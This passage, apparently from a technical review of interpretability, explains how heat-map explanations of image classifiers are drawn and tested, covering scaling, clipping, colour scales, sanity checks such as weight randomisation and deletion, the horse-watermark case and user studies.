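To draw the scores, software has to rescale them to brightness values from 0 to 255. The usual formula is

brightness = 255 × score / largest score in this map

The strongest pixel always gets the value 255, however small its score. Tětková and colleagues point out that two maps can therefore look equally strong even when their scores differ drastically.

Integrated gradients, averaged over four baselines, gave each white pixel a score of 0.125 in the OR network and 0.375 in the AND network. When the two heat maps are scaled separately, each shows two pixels at full brightness (255). On a shared scale that ends at 0.375, the OR network's pixels drop to 85 and the difference is visible.

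Very weak maps cause a further problem. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found that Grad-CAM's raw values were often very close to zero, which makes the division unreliable. Adding a small constant ε to the denominator avoids dividing by zero:

scaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum + ε)

A map whose scores span less than ε then never reaches half brightness. So a weakening map still looks strong until its range approaches ε, and then it fades.

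The remedy is to use one scale for a whole set of images. Tětková and colleagues divide by the 99th percentile of all the scores in the set. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also takes percentiles over a set, and hides scores below a lower percentile. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps concepts such as stripes, estimates the limits of its scale from separate example images. A common scale makes sense only within one method, because different methods produce scores of very different sizes.

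Scaling can also change which color represents zero. Suppose the scores run from −1 to 3, and the software maps the minimum to 0 and the maximum to 1. On the blue-white-red scale that Zennit's *Visualizing Results* describes as its default, white sits at 0.5. A score of zero becomes 0.25, which is light blue, so a pixel that contributed nothing looks like evidence against the class. A score of 1 becomes 0.5, so a pixel that supported the class looks neutral. Julia-XAI's *Getting started* describes dividing by the largest absolute value instead, which keeps zero in the middle of the color scale.

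### The fireboat

Even with a sensible scale, a few extreme scores can leave the rest of the map too dark to see. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a photograph of a fireboat, a ship that sprays water on fires. They used integrated gradients with a black baseline to explain GoogLeNet's probability for "fireboat", and drew positive attributions in green with brightness proportional to the score.

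The picture highlighted the water jets on the left, while the jets on the right and the boat stayed dark. A viewer could easily have concluded that the dark areas did not affect the network's output. But the picture looked much like one that contained only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held just 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, it took about 150,000 pixels to show 80% of the attribution. Gradient times input and guided backpropagation showed a similar pattern.

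The heat maps look dark because brightness is scaled to the largest score. A viewer needs to see the highest-scoring pixels that together make up 75% of the total positive score. In the fireboat photograph, the largest score was about 25 times the score of the faintest of these pixels. With the largest score shown at a brightness of 255, the faintest pixel had a brightness of 255/25, or about 10, which looks black.

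Clipping replaces every score above a limit with that limit. With the limit at the 99th percentile, the ratio fell from 25 to 5, and the brightness of the faintest necessary pixel rose to about 50.

| Pixel | Relative score | Brightness, plain | Brightness, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 25 | 255 | 255 |
| At the 99th percentile | 5 | 51 | 255 |
| Faintest needed to show 75% | 1 | 10 | 51 |

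The pixels in the first two rows look identical in the clipped picture, although one has five times the score of the other. Sundararajan and colleagues accept this loss because it affects only the top 1% of pixels.

Smilkov and colleagues also recommend clipping at the 99th percentile, and say that a gradient map may otherwise come out almost entirely black. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends clipping because outliers in a class activation map can make everything else look roughly equally important.

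Captum by default clips 2% of the total score, which is easy to misread as 2% of the pixels. It adds up the scores from lowest to highest and sets the limit where the sum reaches 98% of the total. The fireboat's top 500 pixels hold 7.7% of the attribution, so its top 2% must lie in about 130 pixels or fewer. By comparison, clipping a million-pixel image at the 99th percentile affects 10,000 pixels. Captum's default would probably leave the fireboat picture nearly as dark as before.

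### What five ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested their pictures on the network that grades retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. Five ophthalmologists took part, and two of them judged each image. They first graded the photograph by themselves, then saw two pictures of the same attributions side by side and chose the one that better supported their evaluation.

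In the first comparison, with 87 images, the doctors preferred the plain picture to the clipped one by about 2 to 1. This conflicts with the paper's recommendation to clip, but the clipping was harsher than in the fireboat example. It capped scores at the 95th percentile and set every score below the 30th percentile to zero.

The plain picture more often missed features the doctors considered important, and the clipped one more often highlighted features they considered irrelevant. A lower limit brightens all the weak scores, whether they lie on a haemorrhage or on healthy tissue. In one photograph of severe disease, the plain picture left out many haemorrhages and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), and both doctors chose the clipped version. When the plain picture covered the essential features, they saw little value in the extra ones. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that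 they had clipped too much, and suggest giving users a slider.

The second comparison, with 51 images, was between the clipped picture and outlines. To draw an outline, the software fills small holes in the map, removes stray specks, groups the remaining pixels into connected regions, and traces the borders of the regions with the largest total attribution. The doctors preferred outlines by about 2 to 1, even though outlines missed important features more often. They cited a missed feature in 31 of the 36 judgements against outlines. The doctors did not compare outlines with the plain picture.

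These results measure preference, and a doctor can prefer a picture because it agrees with a diagnosis already made. If the network relied on the notch at the edge of some retinal photographs, a picture that highlighted the notch would be very useful for understanding the network, even though the notch is "irrelevant" to the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues say that ideally they would have measured how accurately doctors diagnose with each picture. They also warn that designing pictures to agree with experts would only encourage confirmation bias.

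### Blurring, cutting and enlarging

Many tools blur the scores before drawing them, giving each pixel a weighted average of the scores around it. Unlike SmoothGrad, blurring adds no new information about the network. TruLens' *Visualization Methods*, the documentation of another library, lists defaults that include blurring with a radius of 5 and keeping only positive scores.

The order of the steps matters because positive and negative scores can cancel out. If two neighbouring pixels on an edge score 3 and −3, averaging them gives 0 and the edge disappears, unless absolute values are taken first. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes absolute values first, then blurs the map, divides by its 99th percentile and removes everything below a threshold. It tried thresholds for brain images ranging from none to the 99th percentile. A threshold at the 95th percentile leaves the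 top 5% of points in every map, so even a map of a network that had learned nothing would show some bright regions.

Heavy blurring can still be useful. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele joined four photographs into one image and measured how much of a class's positive attribution fell on the right photograph. On the VGG11 network, integrated gradients did better than Grad-CAM after the researchers blurred the integrated gradients scores with a window 257 pixels wide, wider than one of the four photographs. But when they ran a version in which the other three photographs had no connection to the class score, blurring spread some attribution onto those photographs.

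The benefit also depended on the network. Blurring improved gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the values inside a network. Rao and colleagues think this recentring effectively randomises the signs of the contributions, so averaging them no longer helps.

Grad-CAM maps look smooth for another reason. The method may produce a grid of 14 by 14 numbers for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so 196 numbers cover 50,176 pixels. Software usually fills the gaps by bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring values and gives closer ones more weight. If one cell is 1 and the next is 0, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.5, although Grad-CAM never computed a value for it. The curved edge of a Grad-CAM blob comes largely from this interpolation.

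*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) argues that interpolation ignores how the cells relate to the photograph. Each cell's value depends on a patch of pixels, its receptive field, which can extend well beyond the neighbouring cells. The paper's method spreads each value over the photograph in a bell shape that represents this patch. The result has a better physical justification than interpolation, but it contains no more detail than the original grid, which a user could also draw as plain squares.

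### Multiplying by the photograph

Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values as part of their definition. Multiplying a finished gradient map by the pixel values to make it sharper changes what the map means. Smilkov and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the resulting sharpness comes from the photograph.

If every pixel has a gradient of 0.2, the gradient map is flat. But if the photograph has a dark half with values of 0.1 and a light half with values of 0.9, multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives 0.02 and 0.18. The resulting picture shows an edge that is in the photograph but not in the gradient. Black pixels, with a value of 0, always score 0, as they do in integrated gradients with a black baseline.

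### Colours

Colour can distort a heat map even when the earlier steps are correct. *CMasher* (2020), a paper about a collection of colour scales, recommends scales that change evenly in lightness and saturation and keep mostly to one hue, so viewers can order the values without a legend. It uses jet, a rainbow scale common in heat maps, as a bad example because people notice small changes in red and blue more readily than in green.

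Rainbow scales also get lighter and then darker again. *Good Colour Maps* (2015) explains that the main problem is yellow, which is lighter than the colours on either side of it. Where a red spot marks the highest scores, the yellow ring around it can stand out more than the spot.

People often expect darker colours to mean larger values. In *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*, Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020) showed students maps of imaginary animal sightings on another planet and asked which half had more. The students answered faster when darker colours meant more, and this usually held even when the map had an obvious hotspot, as many heat maps do. The expectation that hotspots mean more became important only when the hotspots were reliable clues and stood out strongly. Earlier work had found that people also expect more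 opaque colours to mean more, which on a dark background conflicts with expecting darker colours to mean more. A heat map that runs from black for low scores to bright yellow for high ones therefore goes against a common expectation. The experiments measured speed and excluded students who made many mistakes, so they show that such maps are harder to read, not that people regularly misread them. However, every map in the experiments had a legend, and published maps don't always have one to correct the reader's expectation.

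In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested three colour scales for classifier heat maps: blue-white-red, a softer blue-to-red scale called Coolwarm, and Cividis, a scale designed for people with colour vision deficiency. They recruited 455 people online, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Each person saw 16 photographs with heat maps and judged whether the classifier's answer was correct.

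Accuracy was 51.4%, barely above chance, and the colour scale did not significantly affect it. The scales did seem to affect how people felt about the task. Participants with impairments reported lower confidence, more effort and less efficiency than the others. The table gives the size of each gap, where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap.

| Colour scale | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
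|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Cividis, the scale designed for accessibility, had wider gaps than blue-white-red. One possible reason is that it runs from dark blue to yellow without a neutral middle, so it suits signed scores badly. However, the p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are much larger than gaps of this size would give with 455 people, so those rows probably include fewer participants than the paper lists. Nearly everyone was also guessing, so the task could hardly have shown an effect on accuracy. The study is therefore weak evidence against using Cividis, though it does give good reason to test a colour scale with its intended readers.

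### Laying the map over the photograph

A viewer needs to see both the scores and the photograph under them. Sundararajan and colleagues put the coloured scores over a grey copy of the photograph so that the colours don't mix. The scores still obscure the photograph, so they suggest letting users switch the scores on and off, or drawing outlines. Other designs show the photograph only where scores are high, or make each pixel more opaque as its score rises. Seldon notes that neither of these designs can show whether a score is positive or negative.

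The design doesn't always matter. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which of two classes a classifier would choose. About 200 people saw maps as a jet overlay, and about 200 saw the same kind of map as a photograph with its unimportant parts blurred. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

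Design mattered more when people had to judge the map itself. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) drew Grad-CAM scores that matched an object only roughly as heat maps, contour lines or masks. A mask shows only whether each score exceeds a threshold. Ninety people, 30 for each design, completed 60 trials each. In each trial, participants saw nine versions of one map, with different thresholds or clipping limits, and picked the ones that faithfully captured the object.

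People accepted more versions when the scores matched the object better, but the increase was nearly twice as steep for heat maps and contours as for masks. The extra detail seems to have let people discount faint areas. For one photograph of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine heat maps, while another accepted only three of the masks made from the same scores. With heat maps, the lower cut-off, below which all scores look the same, influenced judgements most.

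People also accepted more versions of a map when the scores spread beyond the object (3.6 on average) than when they covered only part of it (2.4). Blurring and low clipping limits both spread the colour, so they may make people more likely to accept a map without making it reflect the network more accurately.

### Labels

Sundararajan and colleagues want every picture to show the class name, the network's score for that class, and a note on whether the colours distinguish positive from negative attributions. The caption should also give the method and its baseline or layer, the rule for combining colours, the range of the scale and whether other images share it, the clipping limit, and the width of any blur. Readers can't tell how a picture was drawn from the name "integrated gradients" alone, because Alibi by default draws the absolute values and TruLens blurs the scores and drops the negative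 ones. If the raw scores are also available, anyone can redraw the map with different settings in a few seconds, without access to the network.

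## Testing whether a heat map reflects the model

Redrawing a heat map can't help if the scores behind it have little to do with the network. Nobody knows the correct scores for a photograph, so researchers design tests where they at least know how a good map should behave. The least demanding tests, described first, need only the network and a few photographs.

### Randomising the weights

One test is to damage the network and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018):

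1. Compute maps for some photographs with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the maps again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its heat map of a bird looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't depend on what the trained network learned. The main measure of similarity is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

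Randomizing the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 and several smaller networks changed their gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, did not change even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a network.

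A second test randomises the labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. They compare this to shuffling the diagnoses of CT scans. If an explanation stays the same after the shuffle, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses. This test requires a full training run, so it makes sense to randomise the weights first.

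The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. In maps of absolute values, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar by this measure as guided backpropagation's, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing.

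### The dropped signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, argue that integrated gradients only seemed to fail because the researchers had taken the absolute values of the maps before comparing them. They were replying to an earlier paper by those researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018).

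Black pixels also raised the rank correlation. In a typical image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of the pixels are black, and with a black baseline they all score zero, whatever the network. Even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero.

Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, and the correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. It can't fall much further, because integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's change from the baseline, which is the same in both maps. Two maps of the same digit made with purely random gradients have a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

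They say this doesn't show that integrated gradients is trustworthy, only that the test had not shown it to be untrustworthy. They checked only MNIST, but the signed results for Inception v3 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* agree with theirs. The original finding still holds for pictures drawn from absolute values, and some software draws such pictures by default. A user should therefore run the test on the picture people will see, with the same treatment of signs and the same scaling.

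### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Guided backpropagation's maps stayed similar whether or not the researchers kept the signs, so dropping the signs can't explain that result. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that the method partly copies the input image.

For example, suppose a network has eight filters, two copies each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a ReLU after each filter. The class score adds the output of one copy in each pair and subtracts the output of the other. The copies cancel, so the score is 0 for every image, and the gradient is correctly (0, 0).

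Now the network receives a patch with one white and one black pixel, (1, 0). Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, which removes the subtracted copies, and it also drops the filters that the patch doesn't activate. The remaining filters, (1, 1) and (1, −1), add up to (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. Likewise, the patch (0, 1) gives (0, 2), so the method reproduces each patch even though the network's output doesn't depend on its input.

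A layer of random filters behaves similarly, because the filters that an image patch activates tend to resemble it. Nie and colleagues prove that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain. Small filters help, and in their experiments 64 of them gave a clearer copy than 70,000 neurons that each received the whole image.

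Training makes the copy less complete. The early layers of a trained network tend to ignore patches without edges, so plain background disappears and what remains can look deliberately selected. In the trained network VGG-16, the map was almost the same for every class. When a tiny alteration to a panda photograph made the network classify it as "busby", the gradient map changed greatly but the guided backpropagation map barely did.

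### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. It uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory, since the early layers can learn to filter out the irrelevant object during training. In an ordinary photograph of one bird, the relevant parts and the strongest edges are often in the same place, so the maps can change less.

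Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, have two deeper objections. One is that noise passes the test. For two maps A and B, SSIM multiplies a comparison of their average brightness by this factor:

(2 · cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

Here cov is the covariance, var is the variance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get nearly the best possible result. Gradient maps look a lot like noise, which may partly explain why they do so well.

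Binder and colleagues also object that some maps should stay similar after a layer is randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random, so the lake should be dark in the maps from before and after randomisation. Some networks also have shortcuts that carry activations past a randomised layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals after they randomised a layer, so a good map should not have changed much.

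These objections have much less force when every weight is random, and guided backpropagation still failed the test under that condition. The objections do show that the test is a poor way to rank methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of its own image classifier, finds that the maps change, and takes this to suggest that the regions they highlight are what the model sees. The test can't establish that, because maps of random noise would also have changed.

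### Shifting the input

The next test makes a change that should not affect the map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same constant image m to every input and adjust the bias of each first-layer neuron to cancel it. If the neuron has weights w and bias b, the new bias is b − w · m, so

w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

The main experiment changed the coding of handwritten digits from 0 for black and 1 for white to −1 for black and 0 for white. Every neuron and every class score kept the same value.

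Shifting the AND network in the same way changes it from ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) to ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1). A white image is now (0, 0), and the output is still 1. The table shows the scores for this image.

| Method | Black is 0, white is 1 | Black is −1, white is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
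| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on the digits. LRP also failed, because it effectively measures from zero. They then used a picture of a checkered box as the constant. The box appeared in the heat maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, although it had no effect on the network's output.

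The failure comes partly from the user's choice of baseline. A baseline of zeros is a black image in one coding and a white image in the other, so the two maps compare the input with different references. If the user adds the checkered box to the baseline as well as to the images, integrated gradients produces the original map again. The test is therefore a good way to catch a poorly chosen baseline, but failing it doesn't show that the method is unsound. Passing it is also weak evidence that a method is sound, since guided backpropagation passes.

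### Regions that cannot matter

A stronger test uses a network that can't respond to part of the image. Any score there must be wrong.

A common but weaker version uses mosaics. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, join two photographs of one class and two of other classes, and count positive scores on the first two as correct. If the positive scores total 6 on the first two and 2 on the others, the map has a precision of 6/8, or 0.75. This assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. But features of one dog can raise the score for another breed, and a map that correctly showed this would have lower precision.

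Rao and colleagues removed the ambiguity by running each photograph through the network separately, so that each had its own class scores. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners to see whether a method marked the second merely because it looked like the first.

Gradient maps, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients performed almost perfectly, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering such a pixel changes nothing. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. RISE, which covers random sets of regions, gave noisy maps because it credits pixels in the same mask together.

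The test doesn't measure whether the scores inside the connected photograph are right, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A method that only traced the edges in that photograph would get a perfect score.

Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradients. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 2 at two places, but later layers use only the first, so the gradients are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 0.5, so each place gets a score of 1. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives scores of 2 and 0.

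Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured this error in a more realistic network. They modified VGG-16 so that the bottom 54 of an image's 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output, and trained it on ImageNet. Its top five guesses included the correct class for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% without the restriction. They then made images with two objects of the same class, one in the bottom 54 rows.

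The measure runs from 0, when the strip is completely dark, to 100, when nothing else is lit. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49. On images made by combining two photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.7, Score-CAM 19.9 and Opti-CAM 32.7, while EigenCAM scored 51.7, slightly worse than a uniform map. HiResCAM scored exactly 0. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test, so a map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight part of an image that cannot affect the network's output.

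### Planted triggers

Researchers can also train a network so that a known region of the image affects its answer. They teach it to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a small pattern, called a trigger, appears in the image, then check whether the heat map marks the trigger. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods from the Captum library this way. They compared each map with an ideal one that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and averaged the differences over all the pixels.

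Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion almost always did worse than a blank map.

A map can make the trigger obvious and still have a higher average error than a blank map. Suppose the trigger covers 1% of the image. The blank map has an average error of 0.01. A map with 1 on the trigger and 0.02 everywhere else has an average error of 0.0198, although a viewer would spot the trigger at once because it is 50 times brighter than the rest. A map that marked only one pixel of the trigger would have a lower error than the blank one. The results show that most methods spread their scores far beyond the trigger, but they don't show that people would overlook the trigger.

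### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Most networks have no planted trigger or disconnected region. For these, the usual test is deletion:

1. Divide the photograph into patches and rank them by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-scoring patch with black, grey or a blurred copy, and run the network again.
3. Continue down the ranking and plot the class score.

If the map picked out what the network used, the class score should fall quickly as its top-ranked pixels are deleted, but how quickly it can fall also depends on the network. For the white image (1, 1), integrated gradients with a black baseline produces the same map for the OR and AND networks. As the two pixels turn black one after the other, the OR output goes 1, 1, 0 and the AND output goes 1, 0, 0. The map scores better on the AND network, even though no other ranking would have lowered the OR output sooner. Deletion results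 are therefore comparable only for the same network and images.

As with occlusion, the score may fall because the holes look unnatural rather than because evidence is missing, and deletion adds more holes as the test goes on. The colour of the holes can also favour a method that uses the same colour as its baseline. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline compares each pixel with black, and deletion with black turns each removed pixel black.

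One response is to delete the pixels from the training images as well and train a new network on the altered images, so that it learns to handle missing pixels. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that this is impossible when the user has no access to the underlying model. Retraining also tests a different network from the original. Suppose two pixels always match and the original network uses only the first. If the first is deleted, the new network can be just as accurate by using the second, which would wrongly suggest that the first never mattered to the original.

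Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to stay closer to real photographs. In their test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is nearly the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, also notes that methods that fail the randomisation test can do very well on other measures. A dash in the table means the study didn't report a result for that method.

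| Method | Randomised weights | Shifted input | Disconnected photographs | Deletion with blurred patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Pass | Pass | Weak |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass | Strong |
| Gradient times input | Only with signs | Fail | Pass | Weak |
| Integrated gradients | Only with signs | Depends on baseline | Pass | Weak |
| LRP | Weak | Fail | – | Strong |
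| Grad-CAM | Pass | – | Fail | – |

Several people who wrote Binder and colleagues' paper helped develop LRP, which does better in the deletion test. But the conflict has a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on who ran the experiment. Guided backpropagation traces the strong edges of whatever the early layers respond to. Blurring those edges is likely to lower almost any class score, so the method can do well without singling out the evidence for one class.

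Fresz and colleagues recommend checking the tests themselves with a method from psychology. They treat each image as a rater and measure whether a test ranks the explanation methods in the same order across images. If it doesn't, the average ranking poorly predicts the ranking on a new image. Even a consistent test may measure the wrong thing, such as how well maps trace edges.

### The watermark in the horse photographs

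The best-known success of heat maps came from a classifier for distinguishing horses from cars. As *Feature salience* recounts, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut. People often cite the case as proof that heat maps reveal what a network has learned.

*Feature salience* points out that the case had no control. Nobody knew whether LRP would also have highlighted the watermark for a classifier that had no reason to use it. The study therefore added a translucent watermark to photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs and trained networks on three versions of the data:

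- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of each class had it.
- In the third version, no photograph had it.

The networks trained on confounded data used the shortcut. The study measured performance as the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher dog score than a random cat image. For the networks trained on confounded data, this probability was 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 on balanced ones. For those trained on balanced data, it was 0.89 on both.

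The study then ran five methods (deconvolution, integrated gradients, a version of SHAP, and two versions of LRP with the settings from 2019) on every test photograph, with and without the watermark. It divided the average score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever data the network had been trained on. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained without any watermarked photographs.

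A simple edge filter and even the raw brightness of the photograph gave similar results. The study also reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values. The networks performed about as well as before, but the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it for the SHAP version and one version of LRP. The same happened with integrated gradients in two of the three kinds of network. One likely reason is that these methods measure from zero. A bright watermark is far from zero in the usual coding and close to it in the reversed one, so this looks like the same weakness that the input-shift test exposed.

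The study's conclusion that attributions depend little on the network goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The study took absolute values, a step Sundararajan and Taly had criticised in the randomisation test. A network that uses the watermark as evidence for "dog" should give it positive scores for that class, while a balanced network need not, and absolute values would hide this difference. The study also used only one type of network and default settings.

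A feature can also affect a network without being useful for the task. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half the test photographs had the watermark, so the watermark evidently interfered with their predictions. A network trained on balanced data may use the watermarked pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. In both cases, a map that highlights the watermark could be accurate.

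The study is therefore stronger evidence against using these maps to find shortcuts than against their faithfulness. If a method marks the watermark about as strongly whether or not the network uses it as a clue to the class, a marked watermark is little evidence that the network uses it. The map in the horse case was still useful because it drew attention to something people could check. They could compare how often the watermark appeared in each class, then add it to photographs of cars or remove it from photographs of horses and run the classifier again.

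### When methods disagree

Many users compare several methods instead of running any of these tests. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one said they had often seen the methods disagree.

The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two methods have in common. If three features appear in both methods' top five, feature agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both.

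One study compared six methods on two tables of personal data, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both score whole segments, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

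These results don't prove that any of the methods is wrong. On one of the tables, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how fast the output changes and the second divides the output among the features, so both pairs can be right. Part of the disagreement on photographs may also come from comparing single pixels, because two maps that trace the same edge one pixel apart can have a very low correlation.

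The disagreement supports Bordt and colleagues' view that these methods can't all be measuring the same thing. A conclusion such as "the network mainly used the dog's face" is unsafe if it depends on which method someone ran. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

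Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because they can share a fault. In *Feature salience*, all five methods highlighted the watermark even when there was no reason for the network to use it as a clue. Developers can also train a network to produce agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) includes agreement in the training objective, so developers can choose how much the explanations will disagree.

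## What people learn from heat maps

A heat map that passes all these tests is still of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. User studies measure whether people read the scores correctly, whether the scores help them predict or correct the model, and whether they like the picture. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested charts of attributions in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*. People who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions about them correctly.

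### Reading the scores

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read heat maps without using a model. They took 150 short sentences from online reviews and coloured each word more or less strongly at random. Fifty crowd workers, who believed that the colours explained a model's judgement of the review, rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Since the colours were unrelated to a word's length or meaning, any effect of length or meaning on the ratings was a distortion.

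The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the scores. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words cover a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. People also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, which suggests they partly rated what they would have found important themselves. The effects of word length and sentence length appeared again in a German version with 25 people and a fact-checking task.

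In a third experiment, 60 people rated real integrated gradients scores, shown as coloured text, as a bar above each word, or in colours adjusted to cancel the known distortions. Bars removed the effect of word length, because every word has the same space for its bar, but left most of the other distortions. The adjusted colours stopped ratings from rising during the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

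Schuff and colleagues did not test photographs. If coloured area matters there too, a large segment in a LIME map would look more important than a small segment with the same coefficient.

Collaris and colleagues compared three charts of Shapley values for a model that predicts house prices. A bar chart shows each feature as a separate bar. A waterfall plot lays the bars end to end, so that they lead from the average prediction to the prediction for a particular house. A force plot puts all the contributions on one line, with those that raise the price on one side of the prediction and those that lower it on the other. The waterfall and force plots are meant to make it obvious that the contributions add up.

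In the first experiment, 267 people each used two of the three charts and answered nine questions about each. The table gives the chance that a typical participant answered correctly, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Chart | Which features matter most | Direction of the effect | Adding contributions up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
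| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

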